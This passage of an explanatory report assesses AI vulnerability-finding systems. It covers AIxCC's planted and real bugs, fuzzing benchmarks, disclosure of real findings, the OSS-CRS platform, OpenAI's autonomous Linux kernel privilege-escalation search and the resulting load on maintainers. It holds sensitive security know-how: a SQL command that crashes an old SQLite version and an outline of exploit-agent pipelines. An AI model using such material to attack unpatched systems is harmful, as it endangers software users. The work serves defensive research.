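That result sounds worse than it is, because the experiment's setup gave the fuzzers almost no chance of finding many of the 50 bugs. Most of the real bugs could be detected only with AddressSanitizer, which the researchers had left off because LAVA's bugs crash the program even without it. In tcpdump, a network analyser, all 17 known bugs with example inputs required command-line options that the experiment didn't use.

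To check how close the fuzzers had come, the researchers then ran the example inputs for 14 known bugs in the database SQLite and recorded which pieces of code these inputs used. Of those pieces, 34% never ran in any of the fuzzing experiments. A sanitizer would not have helped there, because the fuzzers didn't get far enough to cause the error.

The artificial bugs were much closer than the real ones to code that fuzzers reach easily. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's *main path* as the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs that also had known real bugs, 172 of 204 artificial bugs were at most one step from this path. Two real bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types, could be reached only through at least two functions outside the main path. LAVA plants bugs along the route of an input that already works to ensure that each bug can be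 triggered, which also keeps the bugs near code that is easy to reach.

The AIxCC organisers needed working proofs too, but they wrote their bugs by hand and could put them deeper in the code. Bundt and colleagues found that handmade bugs were about as hard to find as those from the newer version of LAVA. But their sample was only four bugs in one program of under 700 lines, so it is very weak evidence about larger programs like Wireshark or PDFBox.

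FixReverter plants more realistic bugs than LAVA because it removes checks that protect real code instead of adding artificial conditions. In the repaired address-card program, it could delete the line that rejects names longer than the buffer. FixReverter planted nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs this way, and five fuzzers triggered only 219 of them individually. But it couldn't prove that every deletion created a bug that some input can trigger, so the other bugs may be very hard to find or impossible to trigger, and the true total is uncertain again.

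Bundt and colleagues concluded that researchers should improve artificial bugs rather than abandon them. They are easy to make and can show what a tool is good at. In the experiment, a fuzzer that solved equations to get past difficult conditions did best on the artificial bugs. But since no fuzzer found any of the known real bugs, the experiment couldn't show whether the fuzzers would rank the same on real ones.

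### Evidence from language models

A language model can read a function that no fuzzer has reached, so a bug's distance from the main path affects it less. Results for fuzzers therefore may not apply to the systems in the final, and studies of language models are more relevant.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares natural and artificial bugs unusually directly, though in chip designs rather than ordinary software. Twelve models reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs. One version contained a mistake that a language model had made while writing the code, and the other contained an artificial bug, made by changing a single operation in correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and nine of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). One possible explanation is that a swapped operator stands out, while a language model's mistake is harder to notice because the code as a whole looks right.

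The miss rate was three times higher for the natural bugs, but the models still caught over 94% of them. *OpenAnt* cites a similar comparison for software, where detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on artificial test sets such as Juliet than on vulnerabilities from real projects. Some of that gap may come from memorization, because Juliet has been public for years. *ChainVul* (2026) reports that current systems often score near the maximum on handmade vulnerability tests because the examples are so simple.

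In all these tests, the model received a piece of code and judged it. A contest system had to decide where to look in a project with perhaps millions of lines of code, then build an input that crashed the program. The difference in performance between artificial and real bugs could be larger in the contest, since each additional step is another chance to fail.

### Bugs that have survived earlier searches

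The biggest difference between planted and real bugs may be that the real bugs left in hardened software are the ones earlier searches missed, while the planted bugs had never been through such a search. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities.

A system's success rate can depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard bugs in the test. Consider a hypothetical system that finds 85% of easy bugs and 10% of hard ones. If 90 of 100 bugs are easy, it finds an average of 76.5 easy bugs and one hard bug, a success rate of 77.5%. If only ten are easy, the same system finds an average of 8.5 easy bugs and nine hard ones, a success rate of 17.5%.

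Repeated searching can turn the first kind of set into something like the second. Suppose developers run this system on the first set, fix everything it finds, and run it again. If each run has the same independent chance of finding each remaining bug, the averages are:

| Run | Easy bugs present | Hard bugs present | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 77.5% |
| Second | 13.5 | 9 | 55% |
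| Third | 2 | 8.1 | 25% |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 7.3 | 13% |

In practice the decline would probably be steeper, because a system that misses a bug once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

But the argument assumes that the new search tends to miss the same kinds of bugs as the old ones. If years of fuzzing have removed the bugs that are easy for a fuzzer to find, many that are easy for a language model to find may still be there. A model might then do well on hardened code, at least the first time it searches that code.

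Without the 34 bugs that plain fuzzers found in the laboratory, the contest would have had 29 left. The competing systems together found 22 of those 29, or 76%, compared with 86% of the full set. This rough comparison suggests that bugs that plain fuzzers miss are only somewhat harder to find for systems that also use language models.

Hardened software, however, has had much more scrutiny than a few hours of fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz runs for years, people read the code, and by 2026 many of them were also searching it with language models. The 76% also combines the results of seven systems. It is a reason to expect that such systems can find real bugs that fuzzers have missed, but not that they will find three quarters of them.

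The survival argument is weakest for new code, because a mistake in a newly proposed change, like a planted bug, hasn't survived any earlier search. The contest results should therefore be a better guide to checking new changes than to searching old code. Even so, the systems would probably do worse at checking real changes than they did in the contest, because the final included no short, harmless changes.

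The code changes pointed the systems to the relevant 0.2% of a project, which is help they would not normally have when searching old code for a bug that has been there for, say, ten years.

The rules also counted only crashes that a harness could reach, so no system could score by finding a bug in code without one. A similar limit in Bundt and colleagues' experiment left out the 17 tcpdump bugs that needed options nobody had turned on.

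### Why counting real bugs doesn't settle the matter

Another way to evaluate a system is to ignore the planted bugs and count only the real ones it finds. Each one is direct evidence that the system can find flaws that earlier searches missed. But the total number of real bugs in the software is unknown, so the count can't be used to calculate what fraction the system found.

curl is a good example. In May 2026, Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws, had found a single vulnerability in curl. That could have meant that curl had almost none left. But in the autumn he announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release of 14 October would fix 22. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but one vulnerability in the spring was clearly a poor guide to how many others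 people would find within months.

Real bugs can also distort a test that uses planted ones. If researchers assume the original code had no flaws, they count a correct report of an existing bug as a false alarm. *Beyond Single Bugs* acknowledges this problem in its own results. AIxCC avoided it by giving points for real vulnerabilities too.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) counts whatever crashes a model can produce in an open-source project instead of checking for one chosen bug. In 13 of its challenges, none of the three models tested caused a crash, but that alone doesn't show whether the models missed bugs or there were none to find. The benchmark also caps the number of crashes that count in each challenge, which gives every model the same maximum score but doesn't show how many bugs the project contains.

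Statisticians can estimate an unknown total from the overlap between two independent searches. If each search finds 20 bugs and ten are the same, the second search found half of the first one's bugs. If it also found half of all the bugs, there are about 40 in total. But this works only if all the bugs are about equally easy to find. In the invented set with ten easy bugs and 90 hard ones, two runs of the same system would each find 17.5 bugs on average, and about eight would be the same, mostly easy ones. The estimate would be about 38 bugs instead of 100.

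## The real vulnerabilities found during the final

Every one of the seven systems found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. There are three published totals: 18, 25 and 27.

DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities when it named the winners, about five weeks after the final ended. Six were in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and the systems had patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later used the organisers' records to list 25 vulnerabilities across ten projects. Ten of these were in C and 15 in Java, and 12 were patched. The highest count comes from the disclosure process, which Woeste describes. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) chose the security company Ada Logics to reproduce each candidate before anyone reported it to a project, and the company reproduced 27.

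Integer overflows may explain part of the gap between 18 and 25. Four of Zhang and colleagues' ten C bugs are integer overflows, and removing them leaves six, which matches DARPA's C count. But nobody has confirmed this, and it doesn't account for the three extra Java bugs. The last two of the 27 could come from the five unscored challenges, which Zhang and colleagues left out, or from counting one flaw as two.

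The teams' own totals also conflict with the award for finding the most real bugs. FuzzingBrain claims on its website to have found six in the final, while Team Atlanta's published total implies five for Atlantis, but Carney's slides list Team Atlanta as the winner.

The systems patched a smaller share of the real bugs they found (61% by DARPA's count, 48% by Zhang and colleagues') than of the planted ones (80%). According to Carney's slides, all 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java bugs, and three came without a proof. None of the six C bugs was patched. If the systems had had an 80% chance of patching each one, they would have failed on all six less than once in 10,000 times, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps few systems found each C bug, leaving few chances to patch it.

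### What the systems found

The table combines Zhang and colleagues' list of real bugs with their data on the challenges. The last column gives the date of the newest code that the organisers copied from the project.

| Project | Bugs | Type of failure | Harnesses | Code from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | 9 | Includes stack overflows, exhausted memory and a missing class | 6 | June 2025 |
| POI | 4 | Mostly exhausted memory | 17 | June 2025 |
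| curl | 3 | Heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault | 17 | December 2024 |
| shadowsocks-libev | 3 | Integer overflows | 1 | January 2025 |
| Little CMS | 1 | Integer overflow | 15 | May 2025 |
| Mongoose | 1 | Memory leak | 1 | February 2025 |
| systemd | 1 | Abort | 47 | December 2024 |
| Wireshark | 1 | Stack buffer overflow | 47 | March 2025 |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | 1 | Stack overflow | 1 | June 2025 |
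| HertzBeat | 1 | Exhausted memory | 1 | June 2025 |

Over half the bugs were in PDFBox and POI, which both read complicated documents. In Java, a stack overflow happens when functions call one another too many times without returning, for example while reading a file with thousands of nested elements. Java stops the operation before it damages memory. An integer overflow is often harmless too, unless the program then uses the wrong number, perhaps as the size of a buffer.

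Only two of the 25, the heap buffer overflow in curl and the stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, clearly involved access outside a buffer. A crash report alone doesn't show whether an attacker could use either to take over a program.

Some or all of the three unplanned curl bugs may not have been flaws in curl itself, because they all came from one delta scan of a 657-line change that the organisers had written. The organisers had deliberately planted the format-string and leap-second bugs in that change. If they applied their rule that a crash in a delta scan must depend on the change, each of the three unplanned bugs was either an old flaw in curl that the added code exposed or an unintended mistake in the added code. Woeste lists curl among the affected projects, however, which suggests that at least one of the three was in curl's own code. The same doubt about where the bugs came from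 applies to at least three of those in PDFBox.

### Challenges with no planted bugs

Some challenges contained no planted bugs, so they were the contest's closest approximation to a search of ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues report eight such challenges in their text, but their detailed tables show 12 (seven full scans and five delta scans).

The systems found nothing in the five delta scans, which covered curl, FreeRDP, libavif, Little CMS and Mongoose. Judging by their length, these changes were probably stretches of the projects' own development. The curl change, which had puzzled Stenberg in *AIxCC curl details*, covered 51,469 lines in 1,132 files and ran up to 28 May 2025. It seems to have been several months of real curl development, and seven systems found no crash in it.

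The seven full scans covered about 1.3 million lines of code and produced two real bugs:

| Project | Lines of code | Harnesses | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 909,000 | 30 | 0 |
| nDPI | 136,000 | 55 | 0 |
| dcm4che | 105,000 | 1 | 0 |
| HertzBeat | 78,000 | 1 | 1 |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | 53,000 | 1 | 1 |
| jsoup | 36,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Dicoogle | 21,000 | 1 | 0 |

Both bugs were in projects with a single harness. One exhausted the program's memory and the other its stack. The teams found none in OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet. All seven teams together spent an average of about $6,800 per challenge in the final. At that rate, searching these 12 challenges cost roughly $81,000.

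The same systems look much more effective on the planted bugs, finding 54 of 63, but the two results measure different things. The 12 challenges may have contained hundreds of real bugs or almost none, and some systems may have stalled before they finished searching. The results do show that seven systems can search unattended for a week and find very little in code that nobody has prepared for them.

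### From a crash to an accepted report

OSTIF and Ada Logics wanted to send maintainers only proven bugs, because many projects were already receiving large numbers of poor reports. They tested the candidate bugs over several rounds with help from all seven teams and Kudu Dynamics. In several cases they sent a system's patch with the report.

Although all 27 bugs were reproducible, many did not end up as new vulnerabilities. Woeste gives several reasons:

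- The project had already changed the faulty code by the time the engineers reproduced the crash.
- OSS-Fuzz had already found the bug, but the project hadn't fixed it. This happened once.
- The crash fell outside the project's *threat model*, its statement of which attacks the software should withstand.

The first reason is unsurprising because the copies of curl and systemd were already six months old when the final opened, so a flaw in them could have been fixed before any system started looking. When DARPA announced the results, it knew of one such overlap, in which the systemd maintainers had found and patched one of the six C bugs in parallel.

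Under POI's threat model, for example, programs that use the library are responsible for handling its exceptions. Its maintainers tell users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". A web service that opens strangers' spreadsheets with POI should therefore catch the exception, reject the file and keep running. If it doesn't, it may go down, but POI's maintainers regard that as a fault in the service. Woeste therefore treats findings of this kind in POI as non-issues.

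Maintainers might not have accepted all of the contest's own bugs. Of the seven vulnerabilities that the organisers knew about in POI, one made the program request too much memory, the same symptom as most of the real POI bugs. A system could earn full points for finding and patching it, but the project might have closed the same report without action. The 86% success rate on known vulnerabilities therefore applies to reproducible crashes, and the rate for flaws that maintainers would accept could be different.

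Woeste names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. Zhang and colleagues counted ten of the 25 bugs in these projects. POI is missing from Woeste's list because of the threat model, and systemd is probably missing because of the parallel fix. Wireshark and PDFBox are also missing, and no explanation has appeared for either, though PDFBox had more real bugs than any other project. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 findings the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, or how many of the systems' patches they adopted.

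When a maintainer receives a crash, someone still has to check that the flaw exists in the current version, that nobody has already reported it, and that the input could come from an attacker the project has promised to defend against. The contest's automatic check covered none of this. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation and do some of these checks themselves, which seems feasible for a rule as plainly written as POI's.

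### The semifinal's bug in SQLite

The only real bug found in the semifinal was in the database SQLite, and only Atlantis found it. Its history is much better documented than that of any bug from the final. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes the search only in general terms, as the work of language-model agents that imitate how the team's experts audit code, with support from program analysis.

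The flaw was in a part of SQLite that searches text by breaking it into groups of three characters. A user who sets up such a search can add options, each consisting of a name and a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. The code went through the list two items at a time and assumed that every name had a value after it. This command leaves the value out:

```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
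```

SQLite then read one position past the end of the list. It had reserved more memory than the list needed and filled the extra space with zeros, so it read a null pointer and crashed when using it.

The bug was real but not very serious. The read stayed within memory SQLite had reserved for itself, and an attacker would need to make the program run a command like the one above. In most applications, an attacker who can do that can already do worse than crash the database. Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial. SQLite's release notes describe the fix as "Improved robustness".

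The organisers reported the crash on SQLite's public forum on 6 August 2024. Their post, *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), proposed checking that the list has an even number of items, as two similar functions in SQLite already did. SQLite's developers wrote a fix the same day and released it in version 3.46.1. Their first fix also added unneeded checks to the two similar functions. They later removed those checks and adopted the even-number test.

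Atlantis had written its own patch in about 15 minutes. The patch fixes the cause of the bug by checking that a value exists before reading it and returning an error if it doesn't. The bug earned Team Atlanta no points, because the semifinal, unlike the final, scored only planted vulnerabilities.

Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team, cites Atlantis's discovery as the inspiration for testing an AI agent called Big Sleep on SQLite. By early October, within two months of the semifinal, Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite's development code that an attacker could exploit, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. This flaw was more serious than the one Atlantis found, but it may have been introduced after the semifinal.

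### How hardened was the code?

A real bug is better evidence of a system's ability if earlier searches had a fair chance of finding it but missed it. By that standard, some of the 25 vulnerabilities are stronger evidence than others.

The five bugs in curl, systemd and Wireshark are the strongest evidence, because all three projects are widely used and have many harnesses. But the systemd maintainers found theirs independently, and the curl bugs may be partly due to the organisers' change. The Wireshark overflow is probably the best example of a system finding a real memory error in heavily tested code.

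HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization are at the other extreme. Each has only one harness, which suggests that the organisers enrolled them in OSS-Fuzz for the contest, though Zhang and colleagues' table of challenges doesn't record when each project joined. If so, the systems were among the first fuzzers to run on that code, and finding a bug there required no great skill.

Woeste's account gives another reason for caution. Some projects fixed bugs before anyone had reported them, probably because AIxCC teams had already submitted the contest's harnesses to those projects, whose own testing then found the same flaws. Once people had supplied the harnesses, those bugs could be found without a language model.

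In POI, bugs may have survived because nobody wanted to fix them. Years of fuzzing don't remove crashes that developers consider acceptable, so finding a ten-year-old crash doesn't mean earlier tools missed it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with plain fuzzers counted only the 63 known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 real ones those fuzzers would also have found. Running the same fuzzers on the unmodified projects would answer this question and take moderate resources.

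### The missing total

The total number of real bugs is unknown, so the 25 can't be turned into a success rate, but the overlap between teams allows a very rough estimate of how many the systems missed. According to FuzzingBrain's website, other teams also found four of its six real bugs, or two thirds. If those teams found the same share of all the real bugs, the total can be estimated from the number they found. By DARPA's count of 18, they found 16, since only FuzzingBrain found the other two. That would put the total at 24, with six missed by all seven systems. By Zhang and colleagues' count of 25, they found 23, which would put the total at about 35, with about ten missed.

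Six bugs are a tiny sample, and the true number is almost certainly higher, because estimates from overlap undercount hard bugs.

OpenSSL gives a better idea of what the systems may have missed. According to a statement quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), the project announced 12 new vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026, and the company AISLE reported that its AI system had discovered all of them during the previous autumn and winter. The contest had used OpenSSL's code from May 2025. Some of the 12 may have entered the code after that, and others may cause no crash or be in code that the contest's 30 harnesses could not reach. But unless all 12 entered the code after May 2025, OpenSSL contained real vulnerabilities when all seven systems searched it and found none.

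## Results on live open-source software since the final

Several finalists have since run their systems on ordinary open-source projects, with no planted bugs, and reported what they found to the maintainers. Woeste gives totals for three teams:

| Team | Vulnerabilities | Where | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS and the directory server OpenLDAP | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
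| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 projects, including PHP, memcached and the boot loader U-Boot | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other projects, including OpenLDAP | Not reported |

Maintainers have accepted 69% of Fuzzing Brain's findings and 68% of Team Atlanta's. The final could not measure acceptance, because a crash earned points even if maintainers would not have treated it as a flaw. Some maintainers may not have responded yet, so the remaining third of the findings aren't necessarily false alarms.

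These totals can't be used to calculate a success rate because they count only the projects in which a team found something, and a team may have searched many others without success. They also leave out what the searches cost and how many crashes the teams discarded before contacting anyone.

Team Atlanta's first run on live projects is better documented. *OSS-CRS*, a paper from March 2026, reports running a reduced version of Atlantis on eight projects, which ranged from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Some had only just joined OSS-Fuzz, while others had been heavily fuzzed for years. The team says it did not choose them for the number of bugs it expected to find. Each search ran on 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours, with $50 to spend on language models.

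Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet replied about the other six.

If the team ran one search per project, the models cost at most $400. The processors would add about $150 at five cents per CPU-hour, the price used earlier for the laboratory fuzzers. The total comes to roughly $55 per bug, compared with the $2,400 that Atlantis spent per correct proof in the final. The two figures aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that much of the spending in the final was unnecessary. The finalists had little reason to save money, since unspent budget earned no points.

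Ten bugs in eight projects is also better than the two that all seven systems together found in the final's seven full scans without planted bugs. The later searches could run at least twice as long, and the newly enrolled projects may account for much of the difference.

The search ran unattended, but team members chose the projects, read every patch before sending it, and reported each bug through the project's preferred channel.

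The second- and third-placed teams have moved on to newer tools. In June 2026, Trail of Bits took dozens of its engineers off other work and paired them with open-source maintainers. The engineers used models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers review the findings before maintainers receive them, to avoid adding to the maintainers' work. Because so many experts were involved, the result provides little evidence of how well unattended systems would perform.

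Theori's later tool, Xint Code, needed much less help. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, reports that Xint Code found a flaw in the Linux kernel in about an hour from a single prompt. The flaw, known as Copy Fail, let any logged-in user take full control of a machine and affected several of the most widely used versions of Linux.

### Why the contest systems were hard to reuse

All seven finalists published their code, but more than half a year later hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. Team Atlanta examined all seven systems to find out why.

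The most obvious obstacle was that the teams had built their systems for the contest's Azure environment, which shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and it called Azure's software to add machines while it ran. Four teams later released a single-machine version or instructions for setting one up, but Team Atlanta did not.

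The teams also duplicated one another's work, each writing its own software for tracking model spending, sending requests to different AI companies and testing patches. When one of those companies changes its interface, someone has to update each system separately. It was also hard to use part of any system without the rest. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patch agents would have had to rewrite one to work inside the other.

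Cost was also a problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists had hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge, while a small group of developers needs a cheap system that runs on one machine. Without a spending limit, a single system can cost more than $1,000 an hour to run.

Team Atlanta built the OSS-CRS platform to remove these obstacles. It supplies the common services and sets rules for how a system receives a project and returns its results. The operator writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and sets the processor cores, memory and model budget for each. OSS-CRS then prepares the systems' tools, builds the project and starts the search. Preparing the tools doesn't depend on the project, so it is done only once. Because OSS-CRS accepts the OSS-Fuzz format, a system adapted to the platform can in principle work on more than 1,000 projects.

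Each system runs in an isolated environment with its own network, so if one crashes, the others keep running. All requests to language models pass through one program, which tracks each system's budget separately and blocks that system's requests once its budget is spent.

The systems cooperate only by exchanging files. Suppose three of them are working on the original address-card program. A model in the first system writes a card with a 60-byte name, which doesn't crash the program, and saves it in a shared folder. A fuzzer in the second system lengthens the name to 70 bytes, crashes the program and saves the new card as a proof. The third system, which writes patches, takes the proof, adds the missing length check and submits the change to the platform for testing.

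To test a patch, OSS-CRS starts from a saved copy of the compiled project and rebuilds only what the patch affects. This should help with projects that are slow to build, such as Wireshark.

The platform still handles duplicates in a basic way, merging two files only if their contents are identical, as Lacrosse did in the final. Team Atlanta says it could add better methods, such as comparing stack traces, without changing the systems themselves.

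Adapting Atlantis took about one working day for its Java module, three for Multilang and more than four for the C module. The team left out some parts, including the concolic engines, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the final. The main search methods needed almost no changes, so most of the contest-specific code was in the software around them.

In March 2026, Atlantis was the only finalist's system on the OSS-CRS platform. The others were a plain libFuzzer setup and a patch writer based on Claude Code. Team Atlanta showed that such systems can exchange files, but it had not yet measured whether they find more bugs together than alone. OSS-CRS needs at least one existing harness, so somebody still has to write one for a project outside OSS-Fuzz.

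### Prizes and a home for the systems

DARPA offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to encourage teams to integrate their systems into software used in critical infrastructure. Woeste, reviewing the contest's legacy, reports no awards from this money and doesn't link any of the teams' later findings to it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) set up a special interest group for cyber reasoning systems and now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. It has also accepted a third tool, which had a few steps left before the official transfer. The group wants to develop the tools further and agree on good practice for using them.

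OpenSSF and OSTIF, the organisation that managed disclosure after the final, also plan to have people check the systems' reports and proposed patches before maintainers receive them.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a much larger search outside the contest, in which an autonomous pipeline found 948 *local privilege escalation* flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted a patch for each. Such a flaw lets someone who already has limited access to a computer, such as an ordinary user account, take full control of it.

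Only one system found a bug in the kernel in the semifinal, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final.

Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the stages of the pipeline:

1. Scout agents go through the code and select parts that seem worth examining.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and report suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents start isolated virtual machines and try to reproduce each suspected flaw.
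4. Exploit agents test whether a reproduced flaw gives an attacker full control despite the kernel's built-in defences.
5. The pipeline drafts a patch for people to review.

The agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, and 948 of them (55%) passed the fourth stage. They also found 219 flaws that leak information, according to Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) reports that the run took 30 hours.

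The models cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per privilege-escalation flaw. Averaged over all the vulnerabilities the agents reproduced, the cost is about $700 each.

People were already discussing about a third of the flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, which would leave more than 600 that were not. A drafted patch doesn't protect users until the kernel's maintainers have reviewed and adopted it, though some headlines said that OpenAI had patched or fixed the flaws.

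### How the kernel run compares with the final

| | AIxCC final | OpenAI's kernel run |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Commercial models available by mid-2025 | An OpenAI cybersecurity model, unreleased at the time |
| Target | Altered copies of 24 projects | The Linux kernel |
| Where to look | Harnesses supplied, and a code change in 32 of the 48 challenges | Agents chose the code to examine |
| Standard for a finding | A crash that recurs through a harness | A working demonstration that gives full control |
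| Human role | None during the round, but organisers prepared the projects and checked the results | None during the search, but people review the patches |
| Length | 143 hours | 30 hours |
| Cost | $359,000 for seven systems, including $82,000 for models | $1.2 million for models |

The finalists did poorly in the contest's full scans without planted bugs, but this did not settle whether hardened software still contained many serious flaws that an unattended system could find. An automatic search has since settled the question for the kernel, at least, by finding hundreds of serious flaws in little more than a day, all of which had survived years of fuzzing and review.

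The kernel's size explains only part of the total. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, so the run found one privilege-escalation flaw per 42,000 lines. In those full scans, the seven finalists found about one real bug per 650,000 lines, and neither of their two crashes would have met OpenAI's standard. The comparison is rough because most of the seven projects were in Java, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

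The run also shows how serious the flaws were, which the final did not measure. A demonstration that an ordinary user can take over the machine is much stronger evidence that a flaw is serious than a crash is. However, a flaw in a rarely used driver threatens far fewer people than one in code that every Linux machine runs.

Finding these flaws without supplied harnesses is another advance. The kernel agents decided where to look and how to trigger suspected flaws. People at OpenAI still chose the kernel and built the pipeline, but nobody had to mark where outside data enters the code.

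Fikar reports that OpenAI's new model found about five times as many privilege-escalation flaws as an OpenAI model from July, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. The earlier model must therefore have found about 190. If most of the new model's 948 flaws were already in the code when the earlier model searched, the earlier model found at most a fifth of the privilege-escalation flaws there. A later search can thus put an upper limit on the share of flaws an earlier one found, even when the total is unknown.

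The same result qualifies the argument that repeated searching leaves behind only bugs that are hard to find, which holds only if the searcher stays the same. Here the second search was so much stronger that it found more bugs than the first, even though the code should have become harder to search. Better models may not be the only cause, since a larger budget or an improved pipeline would also raise the total. Fikar calls the new model GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Stegmüller's *GPT-6 Cyber* uses the name in its title.

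These results don't show that the contest's systems could have done the same. OpenAI's pipeline is organized roughly like RoboDuck, but it used a model more than a year newer than those in the final, and OpenAI spent nearly 15 times as much on model use as all seven finalists combined. Someone would have to run one of the finalists' systems on the kernel with the new model and the same budget to learn how much their designs contribute.

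OpenAI's search of the kernel also can't give a count of missed bugs, as the contest did, because nobody knows how many privilege-escalation flaws remain, and the next model may well find hundreds more.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Every finding creates work for a maintainer, who has to check the report, decide whether it matters and review a fix. GitHub and Microsoft tested a way to reduce that work in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that AI tools produced thousands of findings in six open-source projects, and that the companies checked these and passed on only 99 of them, as private reports.

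If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 became a report. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because this kind of checking can also merge duplicates and remove correct but unimportant findings. Without it, each of the six projects would have received hundreds of findings on average instead of 16 or 17.

Teams had little reason to filter so strictly in the contest, because a wrong patch usually lowered their score only slightly. A system tuned to win the final would need different settings before it reported to real projects.

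### Has discovery outrun repair?

For a while, maintainers complained mainly about poor reports. Stenberg ended curl's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many low-quality submissions written with AI. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, said the problem changed in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to stronger models. Since then, maintainers have been receiving large numbers of reports about real flaws.

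The OpenSSL team said in August that the number of reports and enquiries sent to its security inbox had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

A proof of vulnerability doesn't solve that problem. It can show a maintainer that a flaw is real, but ten researchers with similar tools can each send a valid proof of the same flaw. The organisers sorted out such duplicates in the final, but real projects have to do this themselves unless a central body does it. In July 2026 the US government announced such a body, Gold Eagle, to receive reports and coordinate repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure.

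Even when a bug report is correct and isn't a duplicate, someone still has to write the fix. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches, according to the *OSS-CRS* paper. Companies can have the same problem with the software they depend on. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects to speed up repairs, including Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat.

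Kernel developers used to fix around 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release, and TechSpot (2026) reports that they now fix nearly 2,000. The maintainers told Tom's Hardware that they are "completely overwhelmed", but they are fixing about four times as many vulnerabilities as before. OpenAI's 948 flaws amount to about half of what they now fix in a single release, and a new release appears every nine or ten weeks.

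AI is now also helping with repair. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws found in its run.

That is good evidence that the kernel's developers are keeping up for now, but fast repair depends on patches that people can trust. When the best agents of early 2026 patched the contest's bugs, about 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct. If OpenAI's 948 kernel patches were correct at the same rate, about 190 would be wrong, and a maintainer would have to read all 948 to find them. A newer model may do better, but kernel code may be harder to repair than the contest's projects.

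The kernel is also unusual because many companies pay people to work on it. The finalists' searches covered many smaller projects, and a library with one or two volunteers can't quadruple its repairs in the same way. A repair also protects only those who install it. Team Atlanta found vulnerabilities in U-Boot, which starts up routers and other small devices, many of which rarely receive updates.
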